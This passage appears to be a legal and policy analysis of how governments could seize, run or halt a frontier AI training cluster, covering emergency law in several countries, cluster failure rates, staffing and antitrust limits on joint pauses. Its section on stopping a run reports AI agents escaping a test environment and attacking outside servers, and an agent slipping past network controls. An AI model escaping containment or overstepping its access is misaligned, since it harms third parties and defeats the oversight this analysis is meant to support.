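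The Act excludes semiconductors, so it does not apply to accelerators sold as chips. The Council could list cloud computing as a crisis-relevant service, which would help keep it available across borders. But the provision on priority requests covers the production and supply of goods, and rented computing time fits that description poorly. Even if the provision were read broadly enough to include it, a cloud company could refuse to give up the capacity it rents out by the hour.

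National laws are stronger. Under rules France rewrote in 2023, the cabinet can requisition any person, company, goods or services needed to meet a current or foreseeable threat to the essential activities of the nation, the protection of the population or the country's defence commitments. Computing time and the engineers who supply it fit this wording more easily than that of either EU law.

### The United Kingdom

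The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or when war or terrorism threatens serious damage to national security. Damage to human welfare includes disruption to communications or to supplies of energy or money. Ministers must be satisfied that the need is urgent and that existing law might be too slow or too weak.

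The regulations can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can, including requisition or destroy property "with or without compensation". An official could use them to take 20,000 accelerators from the invented cluster or to close the whole site. Several limits apply:

- The regulations lapse after seven days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them, and after thirty days in any case, though ministers can make new ones.
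- They cannot ban strikes, impose military service or create an offence with more than three months in prison.
- They must be proportionate, and courts can strike them down under the Human Rights Act.

No government used these powers even during the pandemic, when ministers relied on public-health law and passed a new Act instead. A minister who wanted to stop a training run would have to show that serious damage was occurring or about to occur. A model disrupting the power grid would meet that test, but a worrying laboratory result might not.

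Narrower powers are easier to use. Under the Communications Act 2003, a minister can direct the regulator, Ofcom, to suspend a communications network or service to protect public safety or national security. Ministers can also attach conditions to company takeovers or undo them on security grounds, as they did with Nexperia's takeover of its Newport plant. The takeover power applies only when ownership or control changes, so it would not cover a developer training a model on chips it has rented for years.

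The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, would give the technology secretary a power to direct data centres. As introduced, it would bring most data centres of at least 1 MW under cyber-security regulation, or 10 MW if the owner uses the site only for its own business. If a threat to the security of network and information systems endangered national security, the secretary could order a regulated company to take or stop particular actions, provided the order was necessary and proportionate. A company that disobeyed could face a penalty of up to £17 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever was higher.

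The bill as introduced did not include a separate power to shut data centres in an AI emergency. A minister could try to use the general power of direction, and would have a fair argument if a model were breaking into other computers from the site, but a poor one if the danger came from what the finished model might teach its users, because the systems running it would still be secure.

### China's mobilisation law

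China's National Defence Mobilisation Law took effect on 1 July 2010. When the country's sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity or security is under threat, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress can decide on full or partial mobilisation, and the president issues the order. A 2020 revision of the separate National Defence Law added threats to China's "development interests", a broad term that might cover a blockade of chips.

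After mobilisation, the state can requisition civilian resources if its own reserves are not enough. The law defines civilian resources as the facilities, equipment, premises and other materials that organisations and individuals use for production, services and daily life, which clearly includes data centres. The armed forces tell local governments what they need, and the governments carry out the requisition. Every organisation and individual must accept it, and the law makes no exception for foreign-owned companies. It exempts only a few things, such as a family's home and daily necessities, and supplies for orphanages and care homes.

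The state must return seized property once it is no longer needed, restore anything it altered, and compensate the owner for damage and direct economic losses. A cloud company might therefore recover the cost of broken servers but not the profits from customers it lost, whereas an American owner would normally get the market rent.

The Chinese law also requires men aged 18 to 60 and women aged 18 to 55 to perform defence service if called on, with some exemptions, so the state could require a data centre's engineers to keep working. The state can also impose controls on telecommunications, information networks and energy supplies. In peacetime, officials survey what civilian resources would be available, which gives them much of the information that American officials would have to demand from cloud companies.

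China appears never to have ordered a mobilisation under the 2010 law, and there is no published case of officials using it to take over a data centre. Local governments have more experience with a separate emergency-response law, which lets them requisition property in disasters. In February 2020, officials in the city of Dali seized masks bound for Chongqing. Their superiors made them return the masks and punished those responsible.

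Chinese officials need emergency law less because they can direct much of the country's computing in ordinary times. State-owned telecommunications companies run many data centres, and others depend on public money. In November 2025 Reuters reported that the government had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30 per cent complete had to remove any foreign chips already installed or cancel plans to buy them.

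## Whether seized computing capacity would work without its owners

China's mobilisation law lets officials call up a data centre's engineers along with its machines, but the surviving American seizure powers cover only property. An American official who seized the hypothetical cluster would have 100,000 undamaged accelerators but would still need software, passwords and staff from companies that might be suing the government.

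### What the accelerators depend on

Software has to divide a training run among the accelerators, route the results they exchange, detect when one stops responding, and restart the job without it. Large developers write much of this software themselves. Reflection, an American developer, trained its Beam model partly on 10,500 accelerators over four weeks. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers the company's own scheduler, the placement of related work on nearby chips, and recovery from faults. To train Llama 3, Meta modified Nvidia's library for communication between chips, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

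Running the building takes skill too. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a site with about 83,000 accelerators, where engineers limited each chip to 960 watts instead of 1,200. This let the same power supply feed more chips, and the cluster did about 11 per cent more work. During Llama 3's training, thousands of chips sometimes paused or restarted together, and its data center's power use changed suddenly by tens of megawatts. A new operator who didn't expect this could cause trouble for the utility.

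The times in this table are rough estimates for the invented cluster. They assume that the current holder refuses to help and that the government hires competent people.

| What the cluster needs | Who usually holds it | Estimated time to replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling and power controls | Landlord, cloud company and their contractors | Days to weeks |
| Network configuration | Cloud company | 2 to 8 weeks |
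| Drivers and licences | Chip maker and software vendors | Days, if the vendors will sell to the government |
| Administrator credentials | Cloud company | 2 to 6 weeks, to wipe and reinstall the servers |
| Scheduling and fault-recovery software | Cloud company and developer | Weeks for a basic version, 6 to 12 months for an equally good one |
| Training code | Developer | Weeks using public code, 6 to 12 months for an equally good version |
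| Training data | Developer | 3 to 12 months |
| Weights | Developer | At least the length of the run, here ninety days |
| Encryption keys | Cloud company and developer, each for its own data | No replacement |

The cloud company could remotely cancel every administrator's password within minutes. Officials with physical possession of the servers could regain control by reinstalling them, but that would erase the data on them. Encryption is harder to get around, because operators often keep the keys in a separate system, perhaps in another city. Without the key, an encrypted checkpoint of the model is useless. During a run, a readable copy of the weights normally sits in the accelerators' memory, but it disappears when the power goes off.

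Some of the shorter estimates have a precedent. xAI said its first cluster of 100,000 accelerators began training 19 days after the first rack arrived in 2024. But xAI had its own software, willing suppliers and a team that had planned the site.

Google's clusters would be harder to take over than most. Google designs its own accelerators and the optical switches that connect them, so few people outside the company have run them at scale. But since 2021 Google has been able to use each block of 64 chips as soon as it is ready, which would help a new operator. Its older system of 1,024 chips did not work until engineers had installed and tested every chip and cable, according to Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*.

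### How often large clusters fail

Meta's figures for Llama 3 are still the best-known measurements of how often a large training run fails. Over 54 days, on up to 16,384 accelerators, the run stopped 466 times. Of those stops, 419 were unexpected, or one every 3.1 hours, and about 78 per cent of the unexpected stops had confirmed or suspected hardware causes. Engineers had to intervene significantly only three times, because Meta's software handled the rest.

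If failures rise in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 100,000 accelerators would stop about every 30 minutes. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on a communication library, reaches a similar figure from network links alone. If each link lasts five years (43,800 hours) on average, one of 100,000 links fails about every 26 minutes.

In newer measurements from Meta, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026, *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*) report 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers in a job on about 32,000 accelerators. With eight accelerators to a server, that is one every 2.6 hours, or about 40 per cent fewer per accelerator than for Llama 3. For 100,000 accelerators, however, they report one failure every 18 minutes, whereas the rate from the smaller job would imply one about every 50 minutes. The extra network joining several buildings might explain some of the gap,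 but the 18-minute figure is best treated as the pessimistic end of a range.

Companies measure the useful share of training time in slightly different ways, but the figures are close enough to compare:

| Training run | Accelerators | Time spent on useful training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (Meta) | Up to 16,384 | More than 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 (Google) | Several groups of 8,960 | 93% |
| Three-month run (ByteDance) | 9,600 | Up to 97% |
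| Recurring job (Meta) | About 32,000 | 95 to 97% |
| Ordinary restarts (Meta's calculation) | About 100,000 | 44% |
| Meta's newer recovery software | About 100,000 | 80% |

The last two rows differ only in software. With ordinary restarts, every accelerator sits idle for about ten minutes after each failure, which leaves eight useful minutes out of eighteen. Meta's newer software splits the job into 10 to 20 copies of the model that train side by side. When an accelerator fails, only its copy drops out, and the others pause for about three minutes, then continue.

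A government that seized the building might not get recovery software like Meta's. If the invented developer planned its ninety-day run assuming 80 per cent useful time and the government managed only 44 per cent, the run would take about 164 days. Renting 80,000 accelerators for the extra time would cost about $280 million.

New equipment fails more often. *SIGMA* (2025) reports an average of 5.52 disruptions a day on a newly installed system of just over 1,600 accelerators, which is about seven times the Llama 3 rate per accelerator. A government would probably want the newest cluster, and would then have to deal with its early faults.

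### How long a run would last without repair

If nobody restarted the job, the developer's run on 80,000 accelerators would stop at its first serious fault, probably within 20 minutes to an hour.

If the software kept restarting the training run and swapping in spare servers, the run could continue until the spares ran out. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 per cent a month, with many of the faults needing repair by the vendor. The developer's 80,000 accelerators fill 10,000 servers, so 200 to 500 servers would fail each month. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a training run in which engineers kept four spare servers for every 60 in use. At that ratio the developer would have 667 spares, which would last 100 days at the lower failure rate and 40 at the higher. If it had only 200, they would last 12 to 30 days. These figures are a little pessimistic, because some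 servers work again after a reboot. The run could also continue on fewer chips if somebody who understood the code rearranged it.

Faults that do not stop the run may be more urgent than those that do. A damaged chip can return wrong numbers without reporting an error, and the wrong numbers then spread through the model. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions of this general kind to seven servers, and the investigations took from several hours to several days. In one case, 32 of the model's two trillion parameters had suddenly jumped to extremely large values.

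The engineers who find such faults need to know both the machines and the developer's code. In *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined 62 crashes in which a program had tried to use memory it should not. Infrastructure caused 21 of them and the developers' own code caused 41. In the invented cluster, the cloud company would have to fix the first kind and the AI developer the second, so a government with only one company's help would often be unable to fix a crash. Developers also keep changing a run while it is going. Wan and colleagues describe a job on 1,000 accelerators that ran in 28 separate stretches in ten days because ByteDance's staff and various faults kept stopping it.

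### What the law says about staff

The Defense Production Act's priority power has excluded employment contracts since 1950, and its separate power over energy supplies has the same exclusion, according to the U.S. Code. The general power to allocate "services" does not repeat the exclusion, and the Act defines services very broadly, so an official could try to allocate engineers to a government project. A judge would be unlikely to accept this reading, because it would mean that Congress protected employees from the priority power but not from the allocation power in the same sentence.

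The Thirteenth Amendment, which bans involuntary servitude except as punishment for a crime, is a further obstacle to making engineers stay. In *Bailey v. Alabama* (1911), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that in practice made it a crime to take an advance on wages and then leave the job. American courts also rarely order anyone to perform a personal service contract. An engineer who walked out of a seized data centre might owe his employer damages, but ordinarily could not be forced to return. Engineers whose work visas depend on their employer would in practice be less free to leave.

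Even during the Second World War, an individual worker at a plant the government had seized could stop work without breaking the Smith–Connally Act of 1943, which made it a crime to encourage a strike there. The main exception to the constitutional ban on involuntary servitude is military service. In May 1946 Truman asked Congress for power to draft railway strikers into the army. The House agreed by 306 votes to 13, but the Senate refused. A president who wanted to conscript data-centre engineers today would first need Congress to revive the draft.

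Officials could try to use section 705 of the DPA to make a former employee testify about how a recovery system works, but testimony is a slow way to learn how to run a cluster. An engineer who deleted keys or damaged machines before leaving would be committing a crime, which gives the government some protection against sabotage but doesn't stop engineers from resigning.

The Act authorises a National Defense Executive Reserve of outside experts who volunteer to take senior government posts in an emergency. According to the Department of War's *National Defense Executive Reserve (NDER)*, the Pentagon's members are senior civilians on call, and officials are inviting others to express interest. An earlier executive order required a written finding of an emergency and 72 hours' notice to the national security adviser before a department could call up its reservists. In June 2025 the Army also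 commissioned four senior technologists, including executives from Meta and OpenAI, as part-time officers. Such people could supervise a seized cloud company or negotiate with its managers, but they could not replace the engineers who keep its systems running.

### Whether software and secrets come with the building

The surviving seizure powers refer to plants, factories and facilities. A court might well treat the software that controls the cooling as part of the plant, like the settings on a rolling mill. It would be harder to argue that the plant includes source code held at the cloud company's head office. The AI developer would normally keep ownership of its code and weights, since it is only a tenant.

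The government has a stronger position on copyright and patents. Under 28 U.S.C. § 1498, it can use protected work without permission, and the owner can sue only for compensation. Nvidia therefore could not get an injunction to stop officials using its drivers without a licence. But the right to use software does not provide officials with a copy of it, or with the source code that engineers need to change it.

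In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property and that the government could owe a company compensation for disclosing them. None of the surviving seizure powers mentions trade secrets, so an official who demanded a developer's training methods along with the cluster would have a weak legal basis.

Seizing a working business could also cost the government more than rent. In 1942 the Army took over a laundry in Omaha and ran it for more than three years. The owner had no other plant and lost its customers. The Supreme Court held in *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949) that the owner could claim for the lost value of its customer routes as well as for the use of the plant. A cloud company whose hourly customers moved to a rival during a seizure would have a similar claim.

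### Government laboratories and AI agents

The American government already runs machines of this size. Aurora, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, has more than 60,000 accelerators. According to *Aurora* (2025), its failure rates are similar to those of large AI clusters, and an automated system handles repairs. Argonne's staff could almost certainly keep a seized cluster running once they had learned how it worked.

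Learning to run a seized system might take a while. Workers installed Aurora's last hardware in June 2023, and the laboratory opened the machine to researchers generally in January 2025. Much of that time went on faults in a new design, so a takeover would take less time, but the delay was still long compared with a ninety-day training run. Publicly funded centres have also trained language models, though much smaller ones. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center trained its Salamandra models on a new cluster. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) says that staff had to resubmit the job by hand after each error, and estimates a training time of 215 days for the largest model.

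A company owned by the University of Chicago runs Argonne National Laboratory under contract, so the laboratory's staff do not work directly for the government. The U.S. Code's *Defense Industrial Reserve* distinguishes government plants run by officials from those run by contractors. A government that took over a cluster would probably hire a contractor too.

The other objection is that AI agents now do much of the engineering at leading developers, so a government could need far fewer people. This probably makes the longer software estimates in the table too pessimistic. An agent can read error logs continuously and quickly write a passable job scheduler. *SIGMA* describes a training system that already uses AI in this way, although on fewer than 2,000 accelerators. But an agent cannot replace a failed memory module or recover a lost encryption key. The best agents also come from a handful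 of AI companies, and the government might have seized the run from one of them.

### Three ways to run the cluster

The government could place a rated order and let the owner keep operating the site, seize the site and keep its managers, or seize the site and bring in government operators. The times below are rough estimates.

| Arrangement | Time until the government's work is running | Tasks it suits | Main weakness |
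|---|---|---|---|
| Rated order, owner operates | Days to weeks | Analysing intelligence, simulations, testing or running a finished model | The owner can comply slowly |
| Seizure, managers stay | Days, if staff cooperate | Keeping a site open when its owner wants to close it or move the chips | Staff can resign or side with the owner |
| Seizure, government operators | One to three months for ordinary jobs, longer for a very large training run | Guarding or closing a site, or rebuilding it for use over several years | Loss of software, data and experience |

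A rated order is the best choice for most work that a government wants done on someone else's computers. The cloud company's engineers handle failures, and officials never need the passwords. If the Defense Department wanted 20,000 accelerators for ninety days, seizing them and reinstalling the servers would waste much of that time.

Keeping the managers makes sense when the government's dispute is with the owner, not the staff. If the cloud company went bankrupt and its lenders wanted to sell the chips abroad, officials could take possession and keep the engineers in their jobs, much as the Post Office did with the telephone companies in 1918. This would fail if the managers were loyal to the other side, as in Nexperia's Chinese subsidiaries. It would also secure only the cloud company's staff, and the developer's run would need the developer's engineers too.

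Government operators do best at tasks that need little knowledge of the system. A few technicians could close the site safely, and guards could stop anyone from removing the chips. A delay of a few months might not matter much to a project lasting several years, such as a national laboratory for AI.

The government could shorten that delay by hiring a rival cloud company to run the site, much as the War Department put American Can in charge of a gun plant in the First World War. The rival's engineers would already know the equipment. They would also see the owner's network design and customer list, and the owner would surely want compensation for that.

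## Whether these powers could take over or halt a frontier training run

A frontier training run is a hard case for emergency powers because training one model can use most of a cluster, and officials may want to stop the run more than they want to use the machines. In the invented cluster, the developer is on day 50 of its ninety-day run and is using 80,000 of the 100,000 accelerators. The cloud company owns and operates the accelerators, and everyone involved is American.

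In the first scenario, the Defense Department wants the whole cluster for thirty days to train its own model. In the second, officials learn at 6 p.m. that the partly trained model has broken into another company's servers, and they want the run stopped that night.

| Tool | Trigger | Who decides | Reach | Speed | Likely challenge | Way around it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated order (DPA) | A contract for an approved defence programme | Contracting officer | Time on the accelerators | Days to weeks; hours in some emergencies | Weak if the government really uses the time | Offer a late date or comply slowly |
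| Allocation directive (DPA) | Written defence finding; ratings would not be enough | Commerce | Any accelerators in the country, perhaps including an order not to use them | Hours, if officials hurry the paperwork | "Allocate" does not mean "forbid" | Move the run to a site the order does not name |
| Seizure for military supply | Refusal of a military order; some versions need war | President | Factories; data centres are doubtful | Weeks or months | Computing time is not a product | Fill the order |
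| Communications Act, section 706(d) | Proclaimed war or threat of war | President | Fibre lines, perhaps the cluster | Hours after a proclamation | A training cluster is not a wire facility | Keep training inside the building |
| IEEPA | Declared emergency over a foreign threat | President, then Treasury or Commerce | Foreign customers, lenders and investors | Hours, if an emergency already covers the threat | No foreign interest in the run | Replace the foreign party |
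| Export controls | Security or foreign policy grounds | Commerce | Release of controlled technology to foreigners | Hours or days | Domestic training is not an export | Use American staff and release nothing |
| Federal Power Act, section 202(c) | Electricity emergency or war | Energy Secretary | The site's power supply | Hours | The grid is not in danger | On-site generators |
| Texas disconnection law | Grid operator orders blackouts | Grid operator and utility | New sites of 75 MW or more in Texas | Minutes | A test result is not a blackout | On-site generators |
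| Compulsory survey (DPA) | Defined scope and purpose | Commerce | Records and testimony | Weeks | Safety questions are not an industry study | Keep training while answering |
| Voluntary agreement (DPA) | Finding of a threat to national defence | President's delegate and the Attorney General | Companies that join | Months | Slowing down does not serve defence | Stay out, or leave |

### Thirty days for the government's own model

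The Defense Department should send a rated order to the cloud company rather than the developer. The developer sells access to finished models, so it could claim that the order was for a service it does not provide, but the cloud company could not, because it already sells time on accelerators.

The thirty days would cost $144 million at $2 per accelerator per hour. The hourly customers would lose all their capacity, except any that already held a rated order. The developer would lose a month plus the time to restart, but would save about $115 million in rent. Neither the customers nor the developer could recover much from the cloud company or the government.

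The developer's best hope would be to show that the order was a pretext. If officials had spent the previous month attacking the developer in public, and a similar cluster nearby was available, a judge might suspect retaliation, as Judge Lin did in Anthropic's case. Without such evidence, a court would probably accept the department's claim that it needed the machines.

Although the legal case is good, the resulting model might be disappointing. At the speeds used earlier, 100,000 accelerators perform about 10^26 operations in thirty days. That is roughly five times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 and a quarter of its estimate for Grok 3, which came out in early 2025. If engineers spent the first ten days getting their code to run, the total would fall to about 7 × 10^25. It would be sensible to rent 1,000 accelerators for a month or two beforehand to test everything. Even then, the department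 could probably get a better model by buying access to one that a developer had already trained.

The department's position would be weaker if the developer owned the cluster and had never rented any of it out, because the developer could then refuse a rated order. Commerce would have to use an allocation directive instead, but its policy in eCFR's *Allocation Actions* is to spread allocation orders equitably among suppliers and not to make anyone give up a disproportionate share of the civilian market.

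The policy of dividing orders equitably among suppliers works well for steel, because a ton from one mill is as useful as a ton from another. But suppose five developers each own 100,000 accelerators and the government needs 100,000 in total. An equitable order would take 20,000 from each, and the resulting five clusters, in different places, could not easily train one model. Taking one company's whole cluster would be far more useful but much harder to reconcile with the policy.

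### Stopping the run tonight

Officials should first telephone the developer, because companies stopped work in 2026 when their models misbehaved. In July, about 1,200 AI agents escaped a test environment at OpenAI, and hundreds of them attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* reports that OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning and work on its next model, Astra. On 31 August, Anthropic announced that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. After an agent slipped past network controls on 20 September, OpenAI stopped the affected training run and announced a broader pause for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India.

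A company is also more likely to comply with a request after seeing what happened to others. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to them. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. However, those decisions were about release, and a developer might still refuse to stop a training run that had already cost $192 million in rent if it thought officials had misread the test or a rival was about to overtake it.

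If the developer refuses to halt the run, officials should turn to the cloud company, which can cut it off within minutes and has much less reason to fight. Officials would still need some form of legal order.

A rated order would be an awkward way to halt a training run. Even under the emergency deadlines, the company could take six or twelve hours to answer. The government would also need a use for the computing time, because few judges would believe that renting all 100,000 accelerators for $4.8 million a day and leaving them idle was necessary for national defence.

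Criminal law might work better if the model has attacked somebody. A federal magistrate judge can approve a warrant by telephone at night, and agents can seize property used in a crime. But hacking laws generally punish intentional break-ins, and a developer whose model escaped may not have intended one.

The remaining option is a directive under the DPA's allocation power ordering the accelerators taken off the run. Commerce's rules would first require a written finding that the programme serves national defence, an account of the circumstances, an assessment of the effect on the civilian market, and specific start and end dates. Officials could draft a minimal version in an evening. The cloud company would probably obey, because the Act protects it from liability even if the order later proves invalid. The developer would go to court the next morning, and the stoppage might last two or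 three weeks before a judge ruled.

An order that only stopped the training would leave the developer free to use the last checkpoint, which already contains a working model. If the model has two trillion parameters and each takes one byte, the weights fill 2,000 gigabytes. About 25 of Nvidia's H100 chips could hold them, and a fibre line of 100 gigabits a second could copy them elsewhere in under three minutes. The directive would also have to forbid copying and using the checkpoint, and the weights belong to the developer, not the cloud company.

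### Whether "allocate" can mean "leave idle"

The developer's lawsuit would turn on whether a power to allocate facilities "to promote the national defense" includes a power to order them shut.

The government has some good arguments. The Act's wording on conditions is very broad, and Commerce's own definition of a directive includes orders to stop production. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulations* (2014), Commerce wrote that definition because Congress told agencies in 2009 to publish allocation standards. Congress has renewed the Act several times since. The modern definition of national defence also covers protecting critical infrastructure, and a model that breaks into other people's computers plainly threatens that infrastructure.

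Korean War practice also supports the government's case, because officials then used the Act to tell companies not to do things. In October 1950 they banned most new building for amusement and recreation, and they later rationed aluminium and copper between military and civilian users. Schadlow, writing for the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, quotes Truman in 1952 on the need to "accept curtailment in civilian production where necessary to meet defense requirements".

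Those bans all saved something the military needed, however. Banning the construction of cinemas, for example, left more steel for tanks. Even the gold mine closures of 1942, under an earlier law, were meant to free miners and equipment. Stopping the training run would free 80,000 accelerators and about 120 MW of electricity, but in this scenario the government has no use for either and would be stopping the run because of what the run produces.

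The Act's statement of policy also favours the developer, since the official text on govinfo refers to the "diversion of certain materials and facilities from ordinary use to national defense purposes". Leaving a cluster idle takes it out of ordinary use without putting it to another use. In everyday English, allocating something means deciding who gets it, so giving one user nothing normally leaves more for another.

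An order against one cluster fits badly with the policy of spreading allocations equitably, though that policy is only a regulation and the government could rewrite it. An order against every large training run in the country might count as controlling the civilian market, which requires stricter findings of scarcity and hardship. A dangerous model does not make accelerators scarce, but the government could argue that rented computing time is not a "material" and so the findings are not required.

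The Trump administration has already read the Act very broadly. In early 2026 the oil company Sable asked it to override California law and let a pipeline reopen. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions guide the rest of the executive branch, agreed on 3 March that the Act allowed this. On 13 March the Energy Department ordered Sable to "prioritize and allocate" pipeline services, and oil was moving within days, according to the Roosevelt Institute (2026), a progressive think tank. The case shows how quickly an allocation order can work when it tells a company to do what it already wants to do, but the developer would be fighting an order to stop.

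The major questions doctrine would matter more for a broader order. Stopping one run for two weeks affects one company, and a judge might treat it as a small emergency measure. But the same reasoning would let any president forbid any AI model by declaring that its absence promotes national defence. That amounts to a licensing system, and Trump's June order on advanced models disclaims any authority to create one. Members of Congress are proposing legislation to let the government halt dangerous models, which suggests they doubt it can do so now, though legislators sometimes propose bills only to clarify existing law.

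The developer would probably win in court in the end. The government would have a stronger case if it could put the accelerators to real defence work the same night, because the directive would then divert them in the ordinary sense of the word. But few agencies have work for 80,000 accelerators ready at a few hours' notice, and a judge would ask for evidence of it.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

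Nobody has to decide what "allocate" means if developers agree to stop. In June 2026 Anthropic's policy institute wrote that the company expected to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. On 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", with three steps:

1. Developers would give independent evaluators continuing access to their systems, much as bank supervisors work inside large banks. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for others.
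2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common limits. A model that showed a certain ability, for example, would have to pass certain tests before work continued.
3. Governments, including undemocratic ones, would agree on limits that inspectors could verify.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Google's Demis Hassabis supported the idea within hours. Trump rejected it, writing on social media that the government already had enormous criminal and regulatory power over these companies, according to Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ κόντρα στην έκκληση των ηγετών τεχνολογίας για επιβράδυνση της AI*, a Greek article that draws on the Washington Post. He said only China was pleased by the campaign against AI.

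On 29 September Trump and the heads or senior executives of six companies signed a White House accord. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a commentary newsletter, describes a 308-word document under which each company should monitor its models, set up an internal verification team, hire an outside auditor and give a board committee oversight. The accord uses "should" throughout and contains no deadlines, penalties or requests to slow down.

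Amodei's second step raises an antitrust problem that his first does not. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they condemn some kinds outright, including agreements among competitors to limit output. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that a joint pause looks much like such an agreement. Safety may not be a defense, because in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public.

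The antitrust risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. A developer that pauses on its own has made no agreement. If each developer separately hires the same auditor, which tests models and triggers pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend, though one company's failed test still reduces another's output. A signed pact carries the most risk because, as Felstead points out, the features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, verification and consequences for cheating, would also prove an illegal agreement. Private plaintiffs can claim triple damages, and state attorneys general can sue even if federal officials approve the pause.

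AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, used the term "moat-digging" and suspects that large developers want rules and an exemption to keep rivals out. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under Biden, thinks genuine safety work needs no exemption, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Stanley Woodward, who runs the division now, has offered to meet any developer with a concern. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption but wanted official guidance.

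Existing guidance would cover only part of what Amodei proposes. The agencies said in 2014 that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break the law, which should reassure developers who warn one another about a dangerous behaviour. That statement does not settle whether developers may agree on how fast to train.

### Voluntary agreements under section 708

The DPA already has an antitrust defence that might cover such an agreement. Section 708 lets the president, after finding a threat to national defence or to preparations for it, invite competitors to make a voluntary agreement, which they carry out through more detailed plans of action. The original 1950 version gave companies immunity for anything the president requested under an agreement, according to White & Case (2020). Congress has since made the procedure much stricter.

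A government agency must sponsor the agreement, announce the meetings and normally hold them in public. The Attorney General, after consulting the FTC's chairman, must then find that the agreement is necessary for a defence purpose and that nothing less restrictive would reasonably achieve that purpose. Agreements lapse after five years unless the government renews them, and the Attorney General reports on them to Congress and the president every year.

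A company that keeps to the terms can use the agreement as a defence in a civil or criminal case under antitrust law, including similar state laws, unless it acted in order to break those laws. According to Mondaq's *Antitrust Exemptions For Competitor Collaborations In The Spotlight*, courts have published no decisions on how far the protection extends, and no Attorney General is reported to have rejected an agreement. The lack of reported rejections is most likely because agencies and antitrust officials settle their differences before they submit an agreement.

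The procedure was slow in the pandemic. Trump delegated the power to the health and homeland security departments on 27 March 2020, but FEMA's agreement on medical supplies did not take effect until 17 August. The first plan of action, for protective equipment, followed in December. The Justice Department had used a faster method on 4 April, when it sent five medical distributors a letter saying that it did not intend to challenge their work with FEMA. Such a letter binds only the department that sends it, whereas section 708 also protects companies from private lawsuits.

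The second Trump administration has used section 708 for nuclear fuel and munitions. The Justice Department approved agreements that let nuclear fuel companies plan capacity together, from mining to recycling, and calls the companies' legal protection a "limited antitrust defense". Michael Cadenazzi, the Pentagon official in charge of industrial policy, said the munitions agreements would let suppliers "communicate and work together, essentially collude", according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon aims to sidestep collusion violations through Defense Production Act* (2026).

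### Whether developers could use one to slow down

Suppose three developers agreed not to train a model with more than 2 × 10^26 operations until outside testers had cleared it. The hypothetical developer, using 80,000 accelerators, would reach that limit on day 73 of its ninety-day run and have to wait.

The wording of section 708 suits a limit on training better than the wording of the allocation power does. An agreement under section 708 has to "help provide for the national defense", but it need not increase production or send anything to the armed forces. A president could find that models able to attack power grids and military networks threaten national defence. Because the developers would agree to the limit themselves, nobody would need to read "allocate" broadly. Section 708 would also remain in force if the Act lapsed on 11 December.

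An opponent could answer that the Act exists to strengthen the industrial base, and that both recent agreements aim to increase production. Trump has also argued that whoever wins the AI race wins everything, and on that view a pause would weaken national defence. The Attorney General would have to explain why a less restrictive measure would not work. Independent evaluators inside each company, Amodei's first step, are an obvious alternative because they require no agreement among competitors. The developers would have to show that each of them would keep racing without a shared limit, however good its evaluators were.

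Ferguson's worry about moats applies here too, because three companies that have already trained models above the limit would lose less from it than a fourth that was about to catch up. The section's public meetings and antitrust review offer some protection. However, officials can close meetings to protect defence secrets or confidential business information, and a discussion of training plans would involve both.

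If a president wanted developers to slow down jointly, section 708 would probably be the best existing tool. It would not work against Chinese developers or any developer that refused to join, and it would not protect participants from European competition law. It also needs a sponsor in the executive branch, and Trump has ruled out slowing down.

### Proposals for a new power

Trump's claim that he already has enough power has some support from people who otherwise disagree with him. Lina Khan, Biden's FTC chair, says that existing laws cover dangerous or defective products and that AI companies are not exempt. But she is talking about punishing companies and policing what they sell, not about how an official could stop a training run on short notice.

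Two years earlier, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) were more cautious in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*. They thought the DPA, export controls and IEEPA could achieve some of the aims of a system for tracking and licensing the most powerful models, but that a robust system would almost certainly need new legislation. Events since then mostly support this view. Officials have collected reports, cut off foreign customers and delayed releases, but have not compelled anyone to stop training.

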